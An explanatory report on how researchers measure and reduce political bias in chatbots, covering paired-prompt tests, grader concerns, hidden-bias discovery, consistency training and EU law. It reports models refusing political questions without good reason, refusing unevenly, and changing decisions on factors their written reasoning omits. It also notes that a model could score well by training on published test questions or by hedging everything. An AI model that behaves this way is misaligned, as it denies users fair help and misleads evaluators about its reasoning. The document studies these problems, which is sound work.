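Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large version of this test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test also recorded how often an answer acknowledged the other side and how often a model refused, which ranged from almost never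 for Grok 4 to 9% of the time for Llama 4.

The scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, failures fell from about 69 to 23. When scores are this high, the test can hardly distinguish between good models.

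### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
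- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral questions and higher on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

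OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of the sampled responses have nothing to do with politics, so a more useful figure would be the share of political responses that showed bias. Anthropic found that politics and social issues came up in 5.75% of American conversations with Claude. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.2% of the political ones.

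That would still be low, but the grader looked at each answer separately, so it could not detect whether a model lists more harms when asked about one candidate than about the other. The test also left out answers that use web search, which campaigns such as Israel's are intended to influence.

### When a developer grades itself

In both tests, the developer defined bias, wrote the questions, chose the settings and supplied the grader. It also had reasons to want a good result. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

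Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against GPT-5. The two models agreed about even-handedness in 92% of cases, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. Rival products also scored slightly higher than Claude, which is some reassurance that the grader didn't favour Claude. But two models can agree because they learned the same slant from similar corpora. Claude's and GPT-5's standards also differed in places. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked.

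One setting also favoured Anthropic's models. Claude ran with a system prompt that called for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this and published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test under other conditions. But publication also lets any developer train a model to do well on those questions.

Using human judges avoids the problem of AI graders. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious subjects. Many of the models could be prompted to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Because members of both parties perceived the bias, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisanship. But the study measured how answers seemed to American readers, and an accurate answer may seem biased to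 people who are misinformed.

### Comparing languages

Both companies' published results mainly concern American politics in English. A model could therefore do well on either test and still describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as every commercial model did in Waight and colleagues' recent audit.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can also reveal questions that it refuses in only some of them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. This method needs no agreed standard of neutrality, because it compares the model with itself, but it misses any slant that the languages share.

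### Searching for unmentioned biases

A tester who writes pairs of prompts has to guess in advance what a model might be biased about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by looking for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in the model's written reasoning.

A language model reads 30 sample cases, such as loan applications, and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, another step produces two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without. The model being tested decides on both versions. The researchers then check whether the decisions that changed did so mostly in one direction. If the factor made no difference, about half the changes would go each way.

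Suppose the decision changes in 350 of 2,500 cases, 221 in favour of applicants who have the factor and 129 against. Chance would give about 175 each way, with a standard deviation of 9, so 221 is very unlikely to be luck. The approval rates differ by (221 − 129) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. The method reports a hidden bias only if the written reasoning gives the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the changed cases. It also uses a stricter threshold when it tests more factors, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

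Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 points more often when researchers added a minority religious affiliation, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the changed cases. In hiring decisions, several of the seven tested models favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, a bias that earlier manual tests had not looked for.

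The main tests covered hiring, loans and university admissions rather than political answers. For a political version, researchers could ask a model whether to remove a social media post and vary the author's party. But the method needs a yes-or-no decision, so it would not detect a slant in an open-ended account of a war. It also cannot test a factor unless the suggesting model proposes it.

### Training for consistency

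Researchers have also used paired prompts to reduce slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines covert political bias as unequal treatment of matching subjects from opposing sides, even when the model takes no open position. It lists 38 techniques, including selective caveats, loaded verbs and demands for stronger evidence from one side. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity, it produced ten criticisms, from abuse cover-ups to authoritarianism, but when they made the same request about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered narrower criticism.

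Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. A model must argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, and each request is worded five ways, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. One score, sentiment consistency, measures whether the tone and framing match within each pair. The other, helpfulness consistency, rates how fully each answer does what the user asked.

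A model could do well on either score alone by taking a shortcut. If it hedges everything, its tone is consistent but its answers are useless. If it adopts whatever slant the prompt invites, it is helpful but may use very different rhetoric for each side. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the prompts about tone, another model first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on each topic. A judge then placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the training used the reward

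reward = r(balance) × r(helpfulness)

The balance term is highest at 3, midway between the examples. The terms are multiplied, so a completely unhelpful answer scores zero, however balanced it is.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final test, so Qwen could not succeed merely by learning the final judge's preferences. The researchers also ran Anthropic's published test:

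| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

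Three leading models score about 90% on one measure of political balance and about 40% on another. The percentages mean different things, so both could be correct, but readers learn little from "90% even-handed" unless they know which test was used.

Instructions worked less well than training. Adding the even-handedness prompt from Anthropic's website to Claude Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8%, but mainly because the model helped less. Its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

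The training also affected choices it had not targeted. The researchers asked Qwen to trade off the lives of people from different groups and calculated how many people from one group it treated as equal to one from another. The typical ratio between other racial groups and white people fell from about 38 to 3, where 1 means equal value. On a set of American policy proposals, Qwen's preferences moved towards the centre but stayed on the Democratic side.

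#### Limits of the method

The helpfulness consistency score averages the ratings of individual answers, so it does not measure consistency. A model that fully helps the left and never helps the right would score 50%, the same as one that partly helps both. The sentiment score and Anthropic's test are needed to detect that difference.

The balance term also depends on the two examples that mark left and right. If the model that writes them makes the left-leaning one mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint between them is too far to the right. Phan and colleagues checked examples from several models for this problem but did not test any written by people. They also used single questions about American and Western politics. Nobody has tested whether people who use the trained model change their views less, and developers have not shown that the method works on a much larger model.

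### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list the main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

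Such a list could reveal a heavy reliance on state newspapers. It might include a site like Pravda's, because most domains supply only a few pages and one with thousands would rank fairly high. But official text copied onto a machine manufacturer's site would be listed under the manufacturer's name, and comments under the name of the site that hosts them. Developers also don't have to state in the summary how many times they repeated each source. The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others protect their rights. The requirement sets no standard of balance, so a developer could train a model entirely on government newspapers and comply by listing them accurately.

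The Act has also banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mainly refers to harm to health or finances.

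An accidental slant would rarely meet these conditions. A deliberate, concealed one comes closer, but a regulator would still have to connect it to people's decisions and to harm. That would be difficult because eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved opinion. The ban could more easily apply to a chatbot that deceives people into refusing medical treatment than to one that slightly improves their opinion of a government.

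Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most powerful models should assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. A developer could test for political slant as part of this assessment, but the code does not define what counts as a neutral answer.

### Can a corpus be neutral?

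Critics of all these measures object that no corpus is neutral and that every filter reflects someone's politics. Suppose 60% of web pages about a law oppose it, as do 45% of voters and 85% of specialists. A developer could try to reproduce any of these shares, or give each side half of the text. There are arguments for each choice, and each would produce a different model. Leaving the web text unadjusted is also a choice, since it favours whoever publishes most. Governments have the same difficulty. China's data rules and the American order on "woke AI" both call for truth or objectivity but enforce very different ideas of it.

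The objection is correct about corpora, but it does not show that all slants are equally acceptable. A model that invents a massacre or denies a real one is wrong by any reasonable standard. On subjects where reasonable people disagree, defenders of the measures offer three replies.

#### Disclosure

Developers could disclose what they did and let others judge it, which requires no agreement on neutrality. Public data has already let researchers find state media in CulturaX and trace the stances of Olmo 3. Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic's system card describes the training data of its September 2026 models as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models, which is too little detail for anyone to audit the corpus.

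Full disclosure would still help experts more than ordinary users, who will not read a list of domains before asking about a war. A warning might reach them, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings of bias also made people resist sound corrections. Disclosure makes it possible to check an accusation of bias, but someone has to do the checking and users have to trust the result.

#### Even-handedness as a procedure

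A developer could promise to apply the same rules to both sides without deciding which is right, as a court gives both parties equal time to speak. This works well against unequal refusals. If a model criticises one president but declines to criticise another, it breaks a rule that supporters of either president can accept.

But someone has to choose which two sides a test compares. Phan and colleagues pair "systemic racism" with "rugged individualism", so their test compares an argument that systemic racism is good with an argument that rugged individualism is good. A model that hesitates only over the first argument loses points, although many people in both parties would hesitate over it too. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not be where most people agree, and suggest that developers could aim for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly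 instead.

Someone also has to decide which questions have two sides. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so it must judge where a consensus exists. If both American parties share a mistaken belief about a foreign country, a test built from their disagreements won't detect it. A government that bans the opposition could run an even-handed test that covers only the opinions it permits.

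#### A plurality of models

If no model can be neutral, a society could have many models with different slants, as it has many newspapers. Fine-tuning makes this technically easy. But people may choose the model that agrees with them, and rival models can share a slant. For example, chatbots that all learned about Turkmenistan from the same state newspapers are not independent sources on it.

Ghosh and colleagues propose that a single product show the user several personas with different views side by side instead of one finished answer. This would reach people who never compare chatbots, and it could reveal disagreement that a single answer hides. However, the personas usually run on the same model. They can argue from different values, but they all depend on what that model learned and can't supply facts missing from its training data. The researchers also call for more tests with actual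 users, because most evaluations of such systems have relied on automatic scores or experts.

Letting users adjust a chatbot offers even less variety. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT's personal settings change the tone and presentation of an answer but not the facts. This keeps users from choosing their own facts, but it leaves everyone with any slant in the model's selection of facts. For a disputed event with few independent accounts, adding personas or brands would help less than adding a source that existing models were not trained on.
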